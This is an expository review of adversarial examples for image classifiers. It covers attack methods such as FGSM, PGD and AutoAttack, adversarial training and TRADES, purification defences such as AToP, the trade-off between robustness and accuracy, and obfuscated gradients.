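# Adversarial training on purified inputs: combining robustness and generalisation in defences against adversarial examples

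## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and purification

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. Two widely used kinds of defence are adversarial training, which exposes the classifier to adversarial examples while it learns, and purification, which leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans every image before classification. Their strengths differ, and several groups have tried to combine them. In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the cleaning model itself on adversarial examples and claimed the advantages of both defences.

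### Adversarial examples and threat models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly, searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign each one to a chosen wrong class, and succeeded with every image they tried. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.058 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same images. Many images built to fool one network also fooled another with a different design, or one trained on different data.

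A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make to an input and what the attacker knows about the defence. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) allow the attacker to replace an image $x$ with any valid image $z$ that satisfies $d(x,z) \le \epsilon$, where $d$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is a limit. If the classifier assigns $x$ to its correct class $y$ but assigns $z$ to a different class, then $z$ is an adversarial example.

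The usual choice for small images limits the change to each pixel value separately. A digital colour image stores the red, green and blue at each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each number by at most 8 on the original scale. The size of the largest change is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so this limit is written "$\ell_\infty$, $\epsilon = 8/255$". Another common choice limits the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, often to 0.5 or 1 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes.

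Each limit allows changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, which exceeds an $\ell_2$ limit of 1. But an $\ell_2$ limit of 1 lets an attacker change a single number from 0 to 255, far more than the 8/255 limit allows. Some threat models don't limit changes in pixel values. Spatial attacks such as StAdv shift parts of the picture by small amounts. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also considers "unrestricted" adversarial examples, which a generative model produces from scratch instead of altering an original image.

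A classifier's accuracy under attack also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or computes changes to the input on another model and hopes they transfer. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier both ways. Its accuracy was 50.0% when they computed the changes on the classifier itself, 64.2% when they used an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they used a copy with only ordinary training.

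Clean accuracy, which many papers call "standard accuracy", is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack and threat model, so a robustness figure means little unless both are stated.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Most attacks try to raise the classifier's loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the model with parameters $\theta$ gives less probability to the correct class $y$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

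$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. FGSM computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction, regardless of how steeply the loss rises.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$, and images have thousands of inputs. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, FGSM caused one of their networks to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

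Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the permitted set and recomputes the gradient at each new point. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any image outside the set back into it; for an $\ell_\infty$ limit, it clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. Extra steps strengthened the attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

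The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own training method, but not as a recipe for testing other defences. Croce and Hein identified two reasons. PGD's fixed step size can stall the search. Also, when a classifier is extremely confident, the computer rounds the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. For example, a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues kept 79.7% accuracy under an improved PGD with cross-entropy loss, but only 41.2% when Croce and Hein used a loss that does not depend on the scale of the classifier's outputs.

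Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, with cross-entropy loss;
- the same search with the scale-independent loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, a random search that makes 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The attacks were chosen to search in different ways, because a defence that weakens one kind of search may fail against another. On one model by Xiao and colleagues, FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.3%, while Square Attack alone reduced it to 20.4%.

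Croce and Hein ran the ensemble with the same settings on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over 20 runs at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

They offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that it remains a popular benchmark. But the robust accuracy it measures is only an upper bound, because an image that withstands its four attacks may still be vulnerable to another. The ensemble is also not tailored to any particular defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the whole defence, and for purification the two kinds of attack give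 very different results.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the data small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

$S$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows, for instance all $\delta$ with no entry larger than 8/255. For each image, the inner maximisation searches for the allowed change that most increases the current classifier's loss, which is the attacker's problem. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ (in practice, over the training set). The outer minimisation adjusts $\theta$ to reduce this average. If the inner problem were solved exactly and the resulting loss were close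 to zero, no change in $S$ could fool the classifier on that data, but changes outside $S$ still might.

Training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, a few PGD steps find approximate worst cases, and an ordinary gradient step then updates the classifier on them. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that following the gradient at the true worst case also lowers the outer objective. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, and PGD only approximates the worst case, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily throughout training.

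Adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues, who first made adversarial training practical, used FGSM and gave equal weight to clean and altered images. On MNIST, this cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large $\epsilon$, a network trained only against FGSM learns to handle that narrow set of examples and has no resistance to PGD.

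Their own CIFAR-10 model used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a limit of 8, on the 0–255 scale. It reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, and why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy is a research question in its own right. Adversarial training also needs several additional gradient calculations at every step. Dai and colleagues put the total at several times the computation of standard training.

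### Purification

A purification defence inserts a second model in front of the classifier. With $g$ the purifier and $f$ the classifier, the system's answer to an image $x$ is $f(g(x))$. Lin and colleagues, in their conference slides, write the goal as

$$f(g(x)) = f(g(x+\delta)) = y$$

The purifier has to remove the attacker's change and keep whatever the classifier needs to recognise the picture, and these demands conflict. If it returns its input unchanged, it loses no information but gives no protection. It could block every attack by turning every picture into the same grey square, but the classifier could then no longer tell the pictures apart.

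Many purifiers deliberately damage the image with noise or missing patches, then repair it with a generative model. This is intended to remove the attacker's perturbation. Lin and colleagues write the damaging step as a separate random transform $t$, giving $f(g(t(x)))$. DiffPure, a widely used purifier, adds Gaussian noise and removes it with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from images.

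Purification is attractive in practice because the classifier can stay unchanged. *Keep It Real* (2025) states the principle that purification should work regardless of how robust the classifier is. The extra computation moves from training to inference, because every image must pass through the purifier, and diffusion models are slow.

Adding a purifier $g$ does not change the threat model, which still limits the alteration to $x$, the image that the attacker submits, however different $g(x)$ may look. But the model under attack is now the whole chain $f(g(\cdot))$. Computing adversarial examples on $f$ alone and then checking whether $g$ repairs them only tests the defence against an attacker unaware of the purifier. Attacking the chain is harder because the gradient has to travel back through a long and often random purification process, and a poorly executed attack makes a weak defence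 look robust. *Keep It Real* warns that defences often overstate their robustness when they are not evaluated with strong, tailored tests.

### Three meanings of "generalisation"

Papers on these defences use "generalisation" for three different things, and a method can do well on one while failing on another.

In machine learning, generalisation usually means accuracy on clean test images, which the model did not see in training. A classifier can lose this kind of generalisation as it gains robustness.

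Generalisation can also mean that robustness carries over from training images to test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that it often does not. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, an adversarially trained network's error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% partway through training and then rose to 51.4% by the end, while its loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5% at 4/255. They called this robust overfitting, and hardly any of the remedies they tried worked better than stopping training early. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports much less robust overfitting at 2/255 than at 8/255.

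The remaining meaning is robustness to unseen attacks, which are kinds of attack the defence did not train on. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) studied this directly in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for adversarial training, as Lin and colleagues reprint them. Each row is a ResNet-50 classifier, and each of the last three columns is an attack.

| Trained against | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 1 | StAdv |
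|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| $\ell_2$ | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| several types together | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% |

Robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes gives some protection against $\ell_2$ changes and very little against spatial ones. Training against StAdv, a spatial attack, gives essentially no protection against $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ changes. Training on several types of change at once gives some protection against each, but less than training on that type alone, and it still requires a list of attacks in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained against any change within a limit on perceptual distance, which they estimated from a neural network's internal activations. On a subset of ImageNet, their model classified 32.5% of images correctly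 under all five of their test attacks, compared with 12.3% for $\ell_2$ training and 0.5% for $\ell_\infty$ training.

Whether an attack is "unseen" depends on which attacks were used in training, and the term is sometimes used loosely. *DBLP* (2025), which describes a purifier trained under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, counts $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks as unseen, although they also add small amounts to pixel values. The table suggests that a spatial attack is a harder test.

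Proponents of adversarial training claim high robustness to the attacks used in training, but concede that it lowers clean accuracy and is weaker against other attacks. The main claim for purification is that it defends against unseen attacks. A purifier trained only on clean images is not fitted to any particular attack, so in a sense every attack is unseen to it. *NADD* (2026), another purification paper, still describes generalisation to new attacks without retraining as largely unsolved, and for that reason presents purification as a complement to adversarial training. Lin and colleagues use "generalization" in AToP's full title to refer to unseen attacks. They also claim that AToP roughly preserves clean accuracy, which they say both adversarial training and purification reduce. A gap between robustness on training images and on test images is mainly a problem for adversarial training,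 and researchers usually address it with early stopping and additional data. A purifier trained without adversarial examples does not have this gap, but one trained on them could develop it.

### Three ways to combine the families

Once a purifier sits in front of a classifier, the min-max problem becomes

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f(g(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \Big]$$

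and the combined methods differ in which parameters the minimisation may adjust.

One option is to fix the purifier and train the classifier on its outputs, as Yang and colleagues did in 2019. The classifier then learns to cope with whatever the purifier leaves behind, including the damage done by purification. Another option, used by AToP, is to fix the classifier $f$ and train the purifier $g$ to produce images that $f$ classifies correctly. Ryu and Choi trained both models in 2022, an approach that Lin and colleagues criticise as slow. Placing a ready-made purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier differs from all three approaches because neither model is trained with the other.

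AToP trains the purifier and leaves the classifier's parameters unchanged, so the phrase "adversarial training on purified inputs" is misleading. It suggests a classifier trained on purified images, which is what Yang and colleagues built. In AToP, the loss is computed from the classifier's output, and the gradient passes back through the classifier's frozen layers to the purifier. The purifier therefore learns what makes this classifier err, which a model trained only to reproduce clean images cannot learn.

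That gain puts purification's main claim at risk, because a purifier trained on adversarial examples from an attack could specialise in that attack, just as an adversarially trained classifier does. Lin and colleagues rely on the random transform $t$ to prevent this. They reason that if the transform destroys the attacker's pattern first, it matters little which attack produced it.

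## 2018 to now: why robustness has cost accuracy on clean images

Adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on clean images, and the drop grows with the size of the changes the classifier has to withstand. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with a single network design. Clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training, and with adversarial training it fell to 89.6% at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. When they left half of each training batch unaltered, clean accuracy at 8/255 recovered to 84.7%, but robust accuracy dropped from 41.9% to 37.6%.

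With very few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most visibly on MNIST. As the training set grew, the benefit disappeared, and adversarial training then reduced clean accuracy, even though adversarial examples are extra training images with correct labels. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is inherent in the task or comes from limited data, the training algorithm or the definition of robustness.

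### A model in which the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which no method can avoid the cost. Each example belongs to class $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ with equal probability and consists of $n+1$ numbers, or features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{n+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

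The first feature gives the right class with probability $p$, say 0.95. Each of the other $n$ features follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a small mean, $\eta$ or $-\eta$ depending on the class, so a single one barely helps predict the class. But their average has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $\eta = 3/\sqrt{n}$, the mean of this average is three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average gives the right class more than 99% of the time.

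With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.03. An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and the average of the weak features then gives the wrong class more than 99% of the time. The first feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 doesn't affect its sign. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

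No classifier can have both strengths. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if clean accuracy is at least $1-\gamma$, robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\gamma$$

The proof needs two probabilities. Let $A$ be the probability that the classifier contradicts both sources of evidence when the first feature and the weak features point to the same class. Let $B$ be the probability that it follows the first feature when they point to different classes. Then

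$$\text{clean error} = pA + (1-p)B, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = (1-p)A + pB$$

On clean data, the weak features always have the distribution of the true class. The classifier therefore errs in two cases: when the first feature is correct but it predicts the opposite class, which happens with probability $A$, and when the first feature is wrong and it predicts that class, which happens with probability $B$. Since the first feature is correct with probability $p$, the clean error is $pA + (1-p)B$. The attack gives the weak features the distribution of the other class, so the classifier is now right only if it follows a correct first feature against them, or predicts the opposite of all the features when the first is wrong too. Its accuracy under attack is $pB + (1-p)A$. Multiplying the clean error by $p/(1-p)$ gives $pB + A\,p^2/(1-p)$, which is at least as large because $p$ is at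 least one half. Accuracy under attack is therefore at most $p/(1-p)$ times the clean error.

For $p = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the cap on robust accuracy is $0.01 \times 0.95/0.05$, or 19%. The first feature is wrong in 5% of clean examples, so a classifier with 1% clean error can follow it in at most a fifth of those cases. Under attack, the weak features contradict a correct first feature in 95% of examples, and the classifier again follows the first feature in at most a fifth of them. The cap rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy, which matches the robust accuracy of the first feature alone.

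More training data cannot help, because the bound applies to every classifier, even one built with complete knowledge of the distribution. The bound also holds even for a simple attack that applies the same shift to every example of a class and requires no knowledge of the classifier.

Photographs may not resemble this model. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. But the experiment covered only one pair of digits and a very simple kind of classifier. People are an obvious counterexample, since they seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below machine-learning models on some benchmarks,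 possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

### TRADES: choosing a point on the trade-off

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the balance adjustable. They began by splitting the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

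The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lies within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary, so a permitted alteration can change the classifier's answer.

Reducing robust error can increase natural error. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are points spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

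Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \Big]$$

The first term in the TRADES objective is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second penalises the largest difference between the classifier's output on an image and its output on any permitted alteration of it, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Mądry and colleagues' objective instead compares the output on the altered image with the label, so it has no separate term for clean accuracy. Unlabelled images can contribute to the second TRADES term because it doesn't use labels.

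A larger $1/\lambda$ gives more weight to robustness. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised accuracy under twenty-step PGD by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points, to 81.7%, and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0 points, to 50.6%. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.1, raising $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an easier task.

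On a larger network, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model under a comparable PGD attack. TRADES was therefore much more robust, with a small further loss of clean accuracy. The strongest adversarially trained models of later years still use it.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

A classifier can be robust without losing accuracy if the classes lie far enough apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves this for data in which no image of one class comes within $2r$ of an image of another. A classifier that picks the nearest class is then right on every image and on every alteration smaller than $r$, because the altered image is still closer to its own class than to any other. The paper compared the distances between differently labelled images in standard datasets with the usual attack limits and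 found the classes far enough apart, unlike the stripes of Zhang and colleagues, where neighbouring classes touch.

The theorem does not apply to the model of Tsipras and colleagues, because the model's weak features follow overlapping normal distributions and examples of opposite classes can therefore lie arbitrarily close together. But the classes would look well separated in a finite sample. With 10,000 weak features, two random examples typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, which is more than 80 times the attack limit of 0.06. Large distances within a dataset are therefore weak evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists. People's ability to recognise most altered images is better evidence.

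Training may not find such a classifier even if one exists. Picking the nearest class requires knowing where every possible image of that class lies, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

Limited data is the best-supported explanation. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that in a simple data model, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm or type of classifier. Its experiments on image datasets showed a similar gap. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that the size of the gap depends on the data distribution.

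A linear classifier shows how a small training set can make a model less robust. In any finite dataset, some features correlate with the label by chance, and ordinary training gives them small weights. The errors from these weights mostly cancel out on clean images, but an attacker can make them all add up, as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives an example in which limited data causes both poor robust accuracy and the loss of clean accuracy. The robust solution in this example is a staircase, flat around each point so that small changes to the input don't alter the output. A simpler function can fit the clean data from a few labels, but learning the staircase requires points along its whole length. With a small sample, the robust solution therefore has higher clean error, and the gap shrinks as the sample grows.

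The additional points don't need human labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary model learns from the labelled examples and then labels many unlabelled ones. Robust training then uses both sets. The method nearly closed the gap in the staircase problem. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that it removes the trade-off in linear regression, and reports lower clean and robust error in experiments.

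However, these results concern problems that have an accurate and robust solution. The model of Tsipras and colleagues has none, so even unlimited data would only confirm that the weak features are useful on clean examples. Their experiments also seem to conflict with the staircase, because the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks fell behind that of ordinarily trained networks as the training set grew. Both results could hold for photographs if 50,000 images are enough for ordinary training but far too few for robust training. Testing this requires much larger training sets.

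In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) give an explanation that doesn't depend on the amount of data. ("Purification" refers to the network's weights, not its input.) In their data model, each input combines a few patterns from a large dictionary. They prove that a two-layer network trained on clean data learns the patterns, but that each neuron also picks up a faint mixture of all of them. A clean input contains too few patterns to activate this mixture, but an attacker can activate it strongly by adding a tiny amount of every pattern. The network therefore has almost perfect accuracy on clean test data and near-zero robust accuracy, even with infinite training data. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and makes the network almost perfectly robust.

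So in this setting the goals don't conflict, and the problem comes from ordinary gradient descent. It is doubtful that the same holds for photographs. In the same paper, a ResNet-34 had over 80% clean accuracy and no robustness after ordinary training. With adversarial training, its robust accuracy was above 42%, but the paper gives its clean accuracy only as above 65%.

The remaining proposal, made in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), is to change the definition of robustness. The paper argues that the usual definition requires a model to give the same answer everywhere within the attack limit, even where the true class probabilities change. Under its alternative, SCORE, the model should instead match the true class probabilities at each altered image. A model that matched them exactly would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The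 paper acknowledges that some trade-off remains in practice when data is limited.

SCORE removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, but it doesn't stop the attack. After the attacker shifts the weak features, they look typical of the other class, and a model that reports true probabilities changes its answer. SCORE counts the new answer as correct, even though the attacker's goal was to change it. This is reasonable only if the shift has turned the example into something else, as sometimes happens with photographs when the changes are as large as 8/255.

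### Robust overfitting and generated training data

Robust overfitting also suggests a shortage of data. It is distinct from the trade-off, because clean accuracy stays stable late in training while robust accuracy falls. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 128/255 on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues cut the error on attacked test images from 31.1% to 28.4% just by stopping training earlier. With early stopping, the original PGD training also matched the best methods of the time. Some of the apparent progress since 2017 may therefore have come from the choice of when to stop training rather than from better training objectives.

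In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding far more training data. They used a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training images to generate up to 50 million new ones, each for a specified class that served as its label. They ran TRADES on batches of original and generated images, and with enough generated data, robust overfitting disappeared.

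Clean and robust accuracy also rose together. In 2020, a WideResNet-70-16, a large convolutional network, reached 85.3% clean and 57.1% robust accuracy without generated images. With 50 million of them, the same design later reached 93.3% and 70.7%. The later model also trained for ten times as many epochs, so the extra data was not the only difference. But both numbers could not have risen this much under a fixed trade-off, so limited data must have caused a large part of the earlier loss in clean accuracy. The later model used no outside photographs, and the gain came from making fuller use of the same 50,000.

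Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on generated datasets of different sizes and quality, then fitted a formula to the results. For generated images as good as real ones, it reduces to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

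where $N$ is the number of parameters in the network, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ remains. Following the formula's recommendations, they reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would require about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Their best model used a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, and the exact level deserves little confidence. The conclusion that scaling alone is impractical is much safer.

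To examine the remaining errors, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best model. They judged 727 to be invalid because the images no longer clearly showed their labelled class. Some had become ambiguous, and others convincingly showed the wrong class. If people got all the other test images right, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

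The study was small, its participants were the researchers, and it used images chosen because they fooled the network. Still, it suggests that changes within the 8/255 limit can make about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images look like a different class. For those images, the objection behind SCORE is sound. Excluding them raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.5%, which still leaves many errors on images that people can recognise.

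### Results up to 2026

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) also use the diffusion model that generates the training images to guide the classifier's internal activations. When the classifier trains on an adversarial example, an extra loss term pushes these activations towards those of the frozen diffusion model on a noisy version of the original image. Huang and colleagues find that the diffusion model's activations are varied and somewhat robust. The diffusion model is not needed after training, so the classifier runs at its normal speed.

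This raised a WideResNet-34-10 from 84.6% to 89.2% clean accuracy and from 55.3% to 57.7% robust accuracy without any generated images. The loss in clean accuracy therefore depends partly on the features the classifier learns, not only on the number of training images. A vision transformer trained this way with 50 million generated images reached 95.1% clean and 72.0% robust accuracy, compared with 94.4% and 71.3% for the 2025 model by Wu and colleagues on which it builds.

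The table shows how the CIFAR-10 results have developed. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

| Year | Network | Generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.4% | 71.3% |
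| 2026 | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 95.1% | 72.0% |

Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100% when robustness isn't required, so adversarial training still lowers it by around five points. Harder datasets leave far more room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the largest model of Wang and colleagues reached 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with a smaller perturbation limit of 4/255, Huang and colleagues reached 76.3% clean and 56.4% robust accuracy.

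These results don't settle whether robustness must reduce accuracy on clean images. The drops in accuracy seen in the 2010s were clearly larger than necessary, and more data and better features have each made them smaller. But nobody has eliminated the drop on CIFAR-10, even with 300 million generated images, and a small unavoidable drop would be hard to distinguish from slow progress towards none.

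Most of these models appear on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation procedure when they classify an image, because adaptive attacks have often broken such defences. This rules out most diffusion-based purifiers, so the leaderboard can't be used to compare them directly with adversarial training.

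### Attacks that training did not cover

All the robust accuracies in the table are for the type of change used in training. The model of Tsipras and colleagues shows why they may not carry over to other types. When the attack makes small changes to every feature, adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the first feature alone. If the attacker instead has an $\ell_2$ limit just above 1, they can reverse that feature's sign, and the classifier gets every example wrong. A classifier that averages the 10,000 weak features would still be about 98% accurate, because a change of the same size spread across them only moves their average from 0.03 to 0.02. Which features are robust therefore depends on the attack, and adversarial training keeps the ones that withstand the attack used in training.

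Real classifiers show the same weakness, as Laidlaw and colleagues found, and generated training data has not removed it. Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 against $\ell_\infty$ changes. When Huang and colleagues tested it against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5, it classified 69.8% of images correctly. Wang and colleagues had also trained the same design against $\ell_2$ changes of almost exactly that size, also with 50 million generated images, and that version classified 84.9% correctly. The 15-point gap comes from training on a different type of change.

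Better robustness to the attack used in training doesn't reliably help against other attacks either. A modified version of the same network gained 0.4 points against $\ell_\infty$ changes but lost 1.1 against $\ell_2$ changes. On ImageNet, adding generated images to the training of a vision transformer raised its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy from 51.6% to 54.9%, but lowered its accuracy against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 2 from 53.3% to 50.8%. Imitating the diffusion model's activations improved both, to 55.5% and 55.8%. Dai and colleagues note that an adversarially trained classifier needs retraining for each new kind of attack. Lin and colleagues claim that AToP's main advantage over such a classifier is on these unseen attacks.

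## 2017-2022: the first purifiers and the first attempts to train with them

Between 2017 and 2019, several groups reported purifiers that let a classifier keep much of its accuracy under attack. Stronger attacks soon reduced many of those accuracies to near zero. Two flaws in the original tests explain most of the drop. Some groups computed adversarial examples on the classifier alone. Others attacked the purifier and classifier together, but the purifier's gradients were missing, random or too small to be useful, so the attack failed even though the defence was weak.

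The same flaws affect training, because an attack that fails against a purifier also produces poor training examples.

### Obfuscated gradients, BPDA and EOT

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design denies an attacker a useful gradient. Rounding does this because its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and randomness does it because the gradient changes with every run. In purifiers that apply a network many times in a row, the gradient tends to vanish or explode during backpropagation. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

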